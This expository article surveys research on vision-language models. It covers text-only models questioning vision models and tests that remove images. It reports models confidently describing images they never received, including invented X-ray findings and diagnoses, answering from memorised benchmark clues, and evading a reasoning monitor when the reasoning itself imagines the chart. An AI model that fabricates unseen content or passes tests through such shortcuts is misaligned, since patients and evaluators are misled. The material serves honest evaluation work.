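The list of items also limits what LLaMA 2 can learn about the photo, for the same reason that a caption does. One choice from 11,908 items carries at most log₂ 11,908 ≈ 13.5 bits, so 21 items carry at most

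21 × 13.5 ≈ 284 bits

The resized photo has 128 by 128 pixels with three color values each, which take up 393,216 bits before compression. A few hundred bits are plenty to tell a bulldog from a tropical fish. In principle they could also encode a dose printed on a label, but the system chooses items that resemble the image as a whole, and one digit hardly affects that resemblance.

For tasks that need detail, Zhu and colleagues used a second translation with one token for each of 256 image regions. These tokens make no sense as language, but LLaMA 2 picked up enough of their pattern from ten examples in the prompt to help fill in missing parts of a picture. The 70-billion-parameter version did this better than the smallest one. The largest version did no better than the smallest on blurred photos, so the separate network that turns tokens back into pixels probably accounted for much of the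 result there.

Since so little training is enough, the language model must already be able to use the information. The projector that Lee and colleagues trained for GLM-5.3 did something closer to translation, and didn't have to add the concept of a chart or the ability to reason about one. The experiments on text training help explain why translation can be enough.

Much of the learning had also happened before anyone trained the projector. The encoder had already trained on a very large number of images, often with captions that link visual features to words. In Merullo's experiment, GPT-J often misnamed animals when it relied on BEIT, an encoder trained without captions, which shows how much captions contribute. The frozen language model could use visual information only after another network extracted it and a projector converted it into a usable form.

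Freezing the language model also keeps its ability with text from deteriorating. When Irmiger and colleagues let the weights of Llama 3.2 3B change while it learned image tokens, its scores on language tests dropped sharply at the start, then stabilized and recovered a little near the end of each stage. Mixing in more ordinary text protected the scores better but made training more expensive, and each run already took about 1,500 hours of processor time on high-end chips.

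### A text-only model that questions a vision model

Researchers can also give a text-only model access to images without connecting anything to its layers. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a strong language model with a small vision-language model, and the two exchange messages. Only the small model receives the image and the question. The language model requests the question and a description of the picture, reasons about the replies, and can request more detail. After at most five rounds, the small model gives the final answer based on the conversation.

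The main language model was DeepSeek-R1, which takes only text. Huang and colleagues paired it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They also tested GPT-4o in place of DeepSeek-R1, without giving it the images. Because GPT-4o can take images, its results using another model's descriptions can be compared with its results when given the images directly.

The evaluation used four sets of questions. MMMU has college-level questions with images, MMMU-Pro is a harder version in which fewer questions can be answered from the text alone, and the other two cover mathematics with diagrams. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

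| Setup | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no image | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with image | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 questioning Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o, no image | 48.9 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o questioning Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o, with image | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |

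On every test set, DeepSeek-R1 and its partner scored higher together than either did alone. The partner added 20.4 points to DeepSeek-R1's score on MMMU-Pro. This is close to the 21 points that Lee's projector added for GLM-5.3, though the models are too different to compare directly.

The pair also beat GPT-4o, which was given the images, on three of the four sets. On MathVision the pair led by 12.1 points, but DeepSeek-R1 without any image already led GPT-4o by 6.2 points, so about half of the pair's lead reflects better mathematical ability.

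GPT-4o's own scores better show what is lost when a model gets a picture as words. When it had to question Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the image instead of seeing it, GPT-4o scored 3.7 points lower on MMMU, 6.8 lower on MMMU-Pro and 3.6 lower on MathVision, but 2.7 points higher on MathVista. A description leaves things out, and the small model also sees less well than GPT-4o. The experiment can't separate these two causes of the losses.

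Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model for its role on 12,145 questions. GPT-4o generated both sides of the sample conversations, and the researchers kept only questions for which at least one conversation led to the right answer. With GPT-4o as the questioner, the pair scored 49.1% on MMMU-Pro using Qwen2.5-VL-7B without this fine-tuning and 49.9% with it, compared with 29.4% with no image. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from connecting two existing models and giving them instructions.

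The follow-up questions helped surprisingly little. When the researchers allowed the small model only one reply, scores fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Exam questions may be easier than other tasks to handle in one reply, because they usually indicate which details to describe.

One of their examples shows how a pair can reach the right answer on weak evidence. The question was which plant a botanical drawing showed. On its own, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly chose the grass family. In the conversation, it described long, narrow leaves and added that the plant was probably aquatic or semi-aquatic. The language model judged that the leaves fitted both grasses and sedges, and correctly chose sedges because of the remark about water. That remark was a guess from the plant's shape, and the language model had no way to check it against the drawing.

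Huang and colleagues sorted the MMMU-Pro questions by which setups got them right. In one of the larger groups, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong alone but the pair was right. In the next largest, GPT-4o was right when it had the image but wrong when it depended on its partner, often because the partner had misread or poorly described the picture.

The method also worked on medical images. With Lingshu-7B, a small vision model specialized in medicine, DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.7% on the medical part of MMMU-Pro, compared with 36.0% without images and 59.1% for GPT-4o. But these are exam questions, and the system still got about four in ten wrong, so the result doesn't justify trusting what it says about a patient's scan.

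### What this means for judging safety

A text-only model can't process images by itself, but a system that includes it may still handle them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36.8% on MMMU-Pro alone and 57.2% when connected to a small open vision model, with its own weights unchanged. An evaluator who tested only DeepSeek-R1 might conclude that it couldn't help with tasks that depend on images.

This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't control what users connect to them. A safety case that relies on a model being unable to read screens, maps or laboratory photos would have to rule out help from captioning programs, trained projectors, partner models and people. The test in which GPT-4 sought help with a CAPTCHA illustrates the last of these. The exam results show that being text-only is a weak reason to assume a model couldn't carry out a dangerous task with a partner model,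 but they don't establish that it could, since such a task may need fast or precise sight.

The same facts are a reason not to trust an assembled system too readily. If the medicine app's developer pairs GLM-5.3 with a small vision model, the app can answer questions about labels with GLM-5.3's fluency and medical knowledge, but whether the dose is right will depend on the small model. If that model reads "2 tablets" as "8 tablets", GLM-5.3 may detect that the number is unusually high for the drug, but it can't look at the label itself and can only query the model that misread it.

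A developer therefore has to test the whole system on photos like those its users will send, including blurred and badly lit ones. It also helps to run the same questions with the vision model disconnected. DeepSeek-R1 got more than a third of the MMMU-Pro questions right without it, so a correct answer alone is poor evidence that the system used the picture.

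## Experiments that take the image away

DeepSeek-R1 scored 36.8% on MMMU-Pro in a control experiment that kept the questions but left out the pictures. Researchers use this control in two ways. They count the correct answers to find out how much of a test a model can pass without seeing the images. They also read the replies to find out whether the model declines, meaning that it points out the missing image instead of answering.

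### Question-only baselines

In visual question answering, a program receives a photo and a question about it in ordinary language. A widely used collection, VQA, has about 204,000 photos and 614,000 questions. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how well a program could do on it without the photos. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", always answering "yes" was right 87% of the time. People had written the questions while looking at the photos, so they rarely asked whether a photo showed something, such as a clock tower, unless it did.

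The first few words of a question often give away its answer, so making "yes" and "no" equally common overall would not have solved this problem. Questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and those beginning "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. Goyal and colleagues therefore wanted more uncertainty in P(A | Q), the distribution of answers A given the question Q. They showed workers 24 photos similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A program that receives only the question must give both photos the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong.

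The new collection, VQA v2, was better balanced but not perfect. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable second photo (for example, few photos show a banana that isn't yellow). In about 9% of the pairs, both photos turned out to have the same answer.

Goyal and colleagues measured the effect with a question-only baseline, a model trained and tested on the questions without the photos. It scored 48.2% on the old collection, and a model of similar design that also received the photos scored 54.4%. When they trained and tested both models on VQA v2, the scores were 43.0% and 51.6%, so the gain from the photos rose from 6.2 points to 8.6. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) notes that habits learned from the training questions still helped on the test questions.

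### Phantom-0 and the mirage rate

A question-only baseline is a separate model that never had vision. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues instead tested finished vision-language models with the image left out. They call it a mirage when a model describes an image it never received and shows no sign of doubt. The mirage rate is the share of questions that produce such an answer.

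Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including medicine, biology, maps, art and reading text. A typical question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers sent each question without an image, instructions or any hint that something was missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average, and some newer versions did so more often than older ones.

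The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, "BYR 3342", and put the number of people in a crowd at ninety-eight. Asked the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each described features that would fit its answer. Gemini 3 Pro gave a newspaper's language as Spanish and named two mastheads, but it answered Chinese when its reasoning was turned down.

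Mirages became more common when Asadi and colleagues added the kind of instruction evaluators often use to keep a model's answer close to the picture: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With no picture present, most models then gave confident answers 90% to 100% of the time. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. Software often adds such a line automatically, so it could remain in the message when a photo fails to upload.

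The models declined more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. Asadi and colleagues infer that the apps have extra safeguards. Adding the line about an attachment removed most of this advantage as well. A developer who tries a model in its maker's app may therefore expect it to decline more often than it will in the finished product.

The scoring method affects these figures. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, without access to the question. Every reply that did neither counted as a mirage, even one that described no image, such as a general remark about the moon. To limit such cases, the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to questions that also made sense without a picture.

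Other teams have found similar rates by giving models the wrong image instead of none. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten fields and report mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave ten open models either a blank image or a different real image of the right kind. Its judge compared each reply with a caption of the image the model had received, and the researchers checked the judge against 420 human labels. Before any remedy, the rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2%. Because this judge accounts for the image, lenient scoring alone is unlikely to explain the high rates in *Mirage*.

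### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. They sent each request 200 times with different random seeds and never attached an image. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most frequent single results, but diseases together clearly outnumbered both. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

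The prompt pushed the model towards an answer by stating that there was one attachment, referring to "my" skin mole or brain MRI, and asking for a final diagnosis in a fixed format. The results therefore show what can happen when software wrongly reports an attachment, but are weaker evidence of how often a patient would get such a reply. They also come from a single model. The researchers did not compare the diagnoses with those that real images of these kinds receive. The skew towards disease might partly reflect who asks such questions, since people tend to ask about a mole because it worries them.

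An invented normal result can do as much harm as an invented disease. On Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a chest X-ray that did not exist and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality. Someone with pneumonia who got that reply after a failed upload might put off seeing a doctor.

### Benchmark scores without the images

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare models. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, first with the images and then without them, and kept the prompts the same. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Google's Gemini Pro, 2.5 and 3. Two of the benchmarks use video. The others were MMMU-Pro and three medical or biological sets: VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for general medicine. The result is a mirage score:

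mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Averaged over the benchmarks, each model kept about 70% to 80% of its accuracy without the images. Averaged over the models, the share kept ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, with the medical ones near the top. By the same formula, Goyal's question-only baseline had already reached 83% of the score of its counterpart with image input on VQA v2. GLM-5.3, with the projector that Lee and colleagues trained for it, has a mirage score of 67% on MMMU-Pro.

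The mirage score does not correct for guessing. The VQA-RAD questions in this test all had yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get half of them right. A model that scored 70% with the images would have a mirage score of 71% even if it guessed at random without them. MicroVQA, a test of microscope images, has five options per question. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of its 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 43.8%, compared with 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both figures lowers the ratio to 57%, which is still high for a test about images.

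Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model on every benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them, which means every mirage score is above 50%. But in their later counts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 questions correctly without images on MicroVQA and 758 of 2,000 on MedXpertQA-MM, which correspond to mirage scores of 47% and 49%. These counts may come from a run with different prompts. In a separate check on these two benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the model had learned patterns from published copies of the questions.

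Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research had found similar results in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), using two sets of medical questions named after the journals NEJM and JAMA. Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM set, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA set. Many of these questions include a written case history that may be enough for a diagnosis, so the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for random guessing.

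The team then looked for the source of the extra 18 points by replacing the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, which should make a question easier. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9% with the images but fell to 20.0%, the level of guessing, without them. The original options had evidently given the model a clue, either because it had memorized the question or because certain diagnoses tend to appear with a particular right answer.

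### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To test how well a model could do with such clues alone, Asadi and colleagues revived the question-only baseline with a modern language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is text-only and has about 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions, without the images, from the public training set of ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Qwen had released the model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on the questions before fine-tuning.

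On a private set of test questions, this model outscored every vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also produced explanations for its answers that described features of X-rays it had never received. Some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The comparison was uneven because the small model had trained on 100,000 questions by the same question writers, while the radiologists had to rely on the X-rays. The model's score therefore measures how much the wording and the answer options reveal, and no hospital could use the model to read an X-ray. But a developer could fine-tune a vision-language model on the same training set and report the same rise in accuracy as progress in radiology. The score would not show whether that model had learned to read X-rays or only to use clues in the wording and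 options.

### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers have long known about this problem, and they commonly drop questions that a model can guess correctly after being told the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with leaving out the image without saying so. For guess mode, they gave GPT-5.1 the same questions, told it the image had been removed, and asked for its best guess and its reasons.

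GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said the image was missing and asked the model to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, the model did better in 23 when the prompt didn't mention the missing image, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. Screening questions with the guessing prompt will therefore leave in some that the same model can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question's wording. When it responds as if an image were there, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They did not examine the model's internal workings, and they describe this account as an inference. The added sentence told the model that the image was missing, but it also asked for a guess and written reasons, and the comparison covers only one model. A version that mentions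 the missing image without asking for a guess would help separate these effects.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a different way to screen questions. Every model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images and with no mention that they are missing. The evaluator removes each question that at least one model got right, then tests all the models with images on the remaining questions. The evaluator can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and drop any others that model can answer, but the researchers did not use this optional step.

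Cleaning with three models left about a quarter of each benchmark. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy with images before and after the cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
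| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from random guessing on a fresh test. The cleaning itself lowers scores, so this result doesn't show that the model can't interpret microscope images. The cleaning removes every question that a model guessed correctly without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on the remaining questions. Easy questions are also more likely to be removed, since a model can guess them more often.

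Luck removes many good questions as well. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

so B-Clean would discard about half of a benchmark in which no question gave anything away. The effect is visible in the figures for MicroVQA. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 questions correctly with images and 456 without, so there must be at least 185 that it got right only when it had the image. The cleaned set contains about 37 of these. The other 148 or more were questions on which the image made the difference for GPT-5.1, and they dropped out because one of the Gemini models had answered them blind.

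Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are useful only for ranking the models tested. After cleaning, Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Those two are only 1.1 points apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, or about five questions out of 428, so their order there could easily be due to chance.

### OpenAI's test with missing charts

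OpenAI ran a similar experiment on its own models to test honesty rather than accuracy. It removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and measured how often the models answered anyway. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports rates of 87% for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and 9% for GPT-5 Thinking. During training, OpenAI had removed important content from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. The low rate shows that GPT-5 Thinking had learned to decline in a situation much like its training, but not how it would do in less familiar ones.

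The improvement did not last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking failed on 34.3% of the questions and GPT-5.2 Thinking on 88.8% when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". When the requirements were lenient, the rates were 34.1% and 54%.

OpenAI attributes the rise partly to these strict prompts. A model told to output only an integer can't report that the chart is missing without breaking the instruction, and GPT-5.2 followed the instruction more often. The figures partly support this explanation, but GPT-5.1 faced the same conflict and did no worse with strict prompts than with lenient ones. The explanation also doesn't account for the 20-point rise with lenient prompts. GPT-5.1's rate was nearly four times the one OpenAI had published for GPT-5, although the two documents may not have used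 exactly the same questions or grading.

Strict prompts are normal in software. A developer who wants the medicine app to show the dose in a box on the screen will probably prompt the model to reply with only a number. The developer can avoid the conflict by also allowing a reply such as "unreadable" and checking for it.

The same table shows deception in real ChatGPT traffic falling from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. Both trends can be real because the traffic figure combines many kinds of behavior, such as false claims about using a tool, and missing images probably account for a small part of it. A model can therefore become more honest on average while becoming less reliable in a situation that is very important to a particular product.

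### Results for newer models

The closed models in these experiments date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The developers' publications on missing images are harder to compare. The main safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives no result for the CharXiv test and instead reports on deception in a sample of typical conversations. It does mention a related weakness in a set of health conversations, where GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for missing information. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only harmful requests that combine text and images.

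Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 with 500 prompts that lacked something the task needed. Some mentioned a missing attachment, some were templates with a blank left unfilled, and others referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. According to its system card, Mythos Preview invented the missing material less often than the earlier Claude models it was compared with. Anthropic had selected the prompts because Claude Opus 4.6 tended to fail on them, which makes that model look worse than it would on a neutral sample. The result also combines images with other kinds of attachment, so it can't be compared with a mirage rate from Phantom-0.

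The evidence for open models is more recent. The rates of 45.0% to 88.2% in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* date from October 2026, so the problem had not gone away on its own by then.

### What a score without images can show

A high score without images is evidence against the benchmark. Suppose a model can guess the answers to 70% of a test's questions from their wording. If it also had perfect sight, it would score 100% with the images and 70% without them. Its mirage score would be 70%, even though it used every image it received. Asadi and colleagues accept this, and write that they do not claim that models never use images.

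Comparing individual answers doesn't settle the matter either. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the two replies to a question q about an image x as

r_img = M(x, q) and r_∅ = M(∅, q)

where M is the model and ∅ stands for the missing image. If the replies differ, and the difference isn't random variation, the image had some effect. If they agree, the model may have ignored the image, or it may have found in the image what it would have guessed anyway. The output alone can't show which, so *Mirage Probes* uses the comparison only as an approximate label.

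Grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on the image. Questions whose correct answer changes with the image, such as the pairs in VQA v2, give better evidence of it. Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 of their medical questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers take this as a sign of shallow links between images and answers, but add that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

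Although these models give confident answers when there is no image, the same figures show that they used the images they were given. If GPT-5 had ignored them, it would have repeated the old answer about 83% of the time and could have been right on at most 17% of the altered questions. It was right on about half. Results on the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro support this too, since the three models scored between 67% and 73% on questions that none of them had answered correctly without the images.

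For a developer, whether a model declines to answer when the image is missing matters more than any mirage score, and accuracy is a poor measure of it. On the 175 questions that needed an image, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without one, far below chance, because it often declined to answer. An accuracy table ranks it last among the leading models on that test, although it would have been the safest of them in the medicine app.

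### Hallucination, deception or mirage

Anthropic counts an invented attachment as a hallucination, OpenAI counts an answer about a missing chart as deception, and Asadi and colleagues call such answers mirages. Each term implies that something different went wrong.

Hallucination usually means false or unsupported content, but Asadi and colleagues reserve the term for invented details within an otherwise real task, such as a made-up citation in an essay or an extra object in the description of an actual photo. In a mirage, the task itself depends on something that isn't there. A mirage can also be true. If the medicine app loses the photo and the model replies that the label allows 2 tablets, the label may really say 2. Checking the number would then reveal no error, even though the model had no basis for attributing it to the label.

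OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or its actions. This covers a model whose reasoning records that no chart arrived but whose reply reports a value from the chart. It does not clearly cover a model whose reasoning describes an imaginary chart from the start, because the reply matches the reasoning. OpenAI describes the CharXiv test for GPT-5.2 as measuring whether the model attempts an answer, which could happen in either case. The 88.8% figure is therefore firm evidence that GPT-5.2 answered without charts, but weaker evidence that it misrepresented its reasoning.

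A monitor that reads the models' reasoning could flag the first model, whose reasoning mentions the missing chart. It would find nothing wrong with the second unless it also had a record of which files that model received.

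## Why models answer without the image, and what has been tried to stop it

Vision-language models learn to answer questions about images from examples that pair a question with the right image and answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that this training causes mirages because it gives a model little reason to use the image when the text already makes the answer easy to guess, and because it includes no examples with a missing image.

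### What the image is worth in training

Let Q be the question, X the image and A the answer. Training reduces the average of −log p(A | Q, X). No model can get this average below H(A | Q, X), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and image are known. A model that ignores the image can get no lower than H(A | Q). Proposition 1 of Ahmed and colleagues states the difference between the two:

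H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, X) = I(A; X | Q)

The gap is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Take a yes/no question that the image settles completely, so that H(A | Q, X) = 0. If the text leaves both answers equally likely, ignoring the image costs 1 bit. If the text already makes one answer 90% likely, it costs

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

In the original VQA collection, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, so the photo can add at most 0.14 bits of information on average. The loss is also averaged over the whole training set. If one question in ten is a yes/no question with equally likely answers, and the text alone determines the answers to the other nine, ignoring every image adds only 0.1 bits to the average loss per question.

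A model still gains from using the image when the gap is small, so Proposition 1 doesn't imply that trained models ignore images. When researchers swapped the images in medical questions, GPT-5 changed its answers too often to have been ignoring them. Ahmed and colleagues offer a reason why training might not teach a model to make full use of images. The language model has already learned so much from text that it soon predicts most answers correctly, and the remaining errors give the vision component only a weak signal to learn from.

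Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily strengthen that signal. Zafar, Murali and Vashist, in *Beyond Accuracy*, cite recent work in which reinforcement learning on text alone matched or beat reinforcement learning with images on medical image questions. *ECG Mirage* (2026) adapted a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG) whether a patient would need intensive care or would deteriorate. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, predicted best, so a hospital choosing by accuracy alone would pick that version, even though it did about equally well with the patient's own ECG, another patient's ECG or none. The paper's own method, a form of prompt tuning, predicted less well overall but scored 16.5 points higher on intensive care and 5.5 points higher on deterioration with the patient's own ECG than with someone else's.

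Ahmed and colleagues also gave five models 4,751 questions with and without the images. Images raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM to 77 points on questions about scanned documents. Without the images, the models declined 43% of the document questions but almost none of the microscopy questions in MicroVQA, where images added only 3 points. This difference seems to fit the theory, but question format may also explain it. The document questions are open-ended, while the microscopy questions are multiple-choice, and a list of options may encourage a model to pick one. Among multiple-choice questions alone, or open-ended ones alone, the link between how much images helped and how often models declined without them almost disappeared.

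### Filling in a missing image

A model could make full use of every image in training and still answer when no image arrives. The loss depends only on the inputs that training includes. If these never include a missing or mismatched image, the model's behavior on such inputs has no effect on the loss, and training neither rewards nor punishes it. Proposition 2 starts from this fact and adds an assumption, that the model behaves as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

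p(a | q, ∅) = Σₓ p(a | q, x) p̂(x | q)

Here p̂(x | q) is how likely image x seems, given the question, and ∅ again marks the missing image. Suppose that 70% of the medicine labels that people photograph allow 2 tablets a day, 20% allow 1 and 10% allow 8. A model that had learned these proportions but received no photo would answer "2" with probability 0.7. Ahmed and colleagues simplify further by replacing the average with the single most likely image, which would make the answer "2" nearly every time. The average seems to fit the evidence better, since Gemini 3 Pro gave a range of diagnoses when Asadi and colleagues asked it 200 times about the same nonexistent scan.

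The same idea may explain the skew towards disease. Images get into training data because they show something worth discussing, so an image that goes with a medical question is likely to be abnormal. Comparing the invented diagnoses with those in the training data would test this directly, but outsiders can't do that for a closed model.

If p̂ matches the training data, the sum equals p(a | q), the same output as the best model that ignores the image. So we can't tell from the answers alone whether a model filled in an image or used only the wording of the question.

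### Looking for mirages inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for that difference in models' activations, the vectors that a model computes as it runs. They ran two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, on each question with and without its image. They labeled a model's reply with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if it declined to answer without the image. They left out all other cases.

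A probe is a small classifier that predicts such a label from the activations. The simplest kind computes

p(mirage-like) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is an activation vector, w and b are learned, and σ converts any number into a probability. A probe can score well for the wrong reason, for example because questions on one topic tend to get the same label. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They then looked for questions where two wordings, asked about the same image, had received different labels.

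Simple probes of the vectors that pass between layers, trained on these pairs, chose the right label 57% to 75% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier given only the words of the replies scored 45% to 67%. The probes did better in every comparison, but sometimes only slightly, as with Qwen3-VL-32B on MMMU-Pro, where the probe scored 57.8% and the classifier 54.8%. When the researchers trained on all the examples instead of matched pairs, the word classifier beat these probes every time.

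Another type of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 97% on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD. However, a reply counted as non-mirage-like exactly when the model declined to answer without the image, and this probe used activations from that run, so it may have detected only that the model had declined.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two causes of mirages. One is textual bias, where the model answers from the wording alone. The other is a spurious image, where the model builds an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. If they are right, removing clues from the wording could reduce textual bias but not spurious images.

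Their evidence is a difference between benchmarks. Probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where 98% of the mirage-like replies concerned questions that GPT-5-mini judged unanswerable without the image. The share was 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question alone helps a model find the right answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q₀)

Q₀ is the uninformative prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5-2B, the average PHI was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the questions made the right answer less likely. The researchers infer that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images. But PHI concerns only right answers, and a question's wording can also push a model towards a wrong answer without any internal picture. Sorting the questions by whether they need an image should have helped the probes if two mechanisms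 were confusing them, but probes trained on the sorted questions scored only 58% to 61%. The researchers say that a model may need the image for different questions than a person would.

Probes can show that activations contain information about a label, but not that the model uses this information or that it amounts to a picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their two mechanisms a hypothesis for this reason. A stronger test would be to change the activations in the direction a probe has found and check whether the model starts declining to answer.

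### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues designed a remedy called TIDE, which works whether or not there are two mechanisms. Its first stage is meant to make ignoring the image costly. In the theory, the model compares K candidate images for the same question, and each image x gets a score for how much it raises the probability of the correct answer a:

S(x) = log p(a | q, x) − log p(a | q, ∅)

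loss = −log [exp S(x₀) / Σₖ exp S(xₖ)]

Of the K candidate images, x₀ is the right one. A model that ignores images gives all K the same score, so its loss is log K, or about 2.3 bits for five images. A model that uses them can get a lower loss. The team proves that when this loss is added to the usual one, no model that ignores images can be optimal, as long as images carry some information about the answers.

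However, the theorem doesn't apply to the contrast the team used in its main training. That version uses cosine similarity to compare a vector for the question with vectors for five sets of images, and never uses the answer. When the team tried the theorem's contrast separately, mirages stayed close to their original rate. It could not help with missing images because the term log p(a | q, ∅) is the same for every candidate and cancels out, so the loss never trains the model's response to a missing image. The cosine version didn't reduce mirages by itself either, and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B it raised the rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

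The second stage does the main work, and it is much simpler. The team took 3,000 questions and used each of them four times:

- with the right image and the correct answer
- with a black image
- with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray for a question about a chest X-ray
- with an image from a different field

In the last three cases, the model learns to reply that the image is blank or doesn't show what the question is about. The training changes only small matrices added to the language model.

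The team applied both stages to ten open models, in 15 training runs. On 1,000 new questions, mirage rates were between 45.0% and 88.2% before training and between 2.9% and 18.1% after. Human labels on a smaller sample suggest the automatic judge overcounts mirages but confirm the improvement. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, people put the rate at 39.4% before training and 11.8% after one of the runs, compared with the judge's 44.8% and 13.9%.

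The strongest support for Proposition 2 comes from training the same model on only some of the examples.

| Training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirage rate (%) | False abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| Right images and black images | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Right images and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| All four versions | 6.1 | 22.2 |
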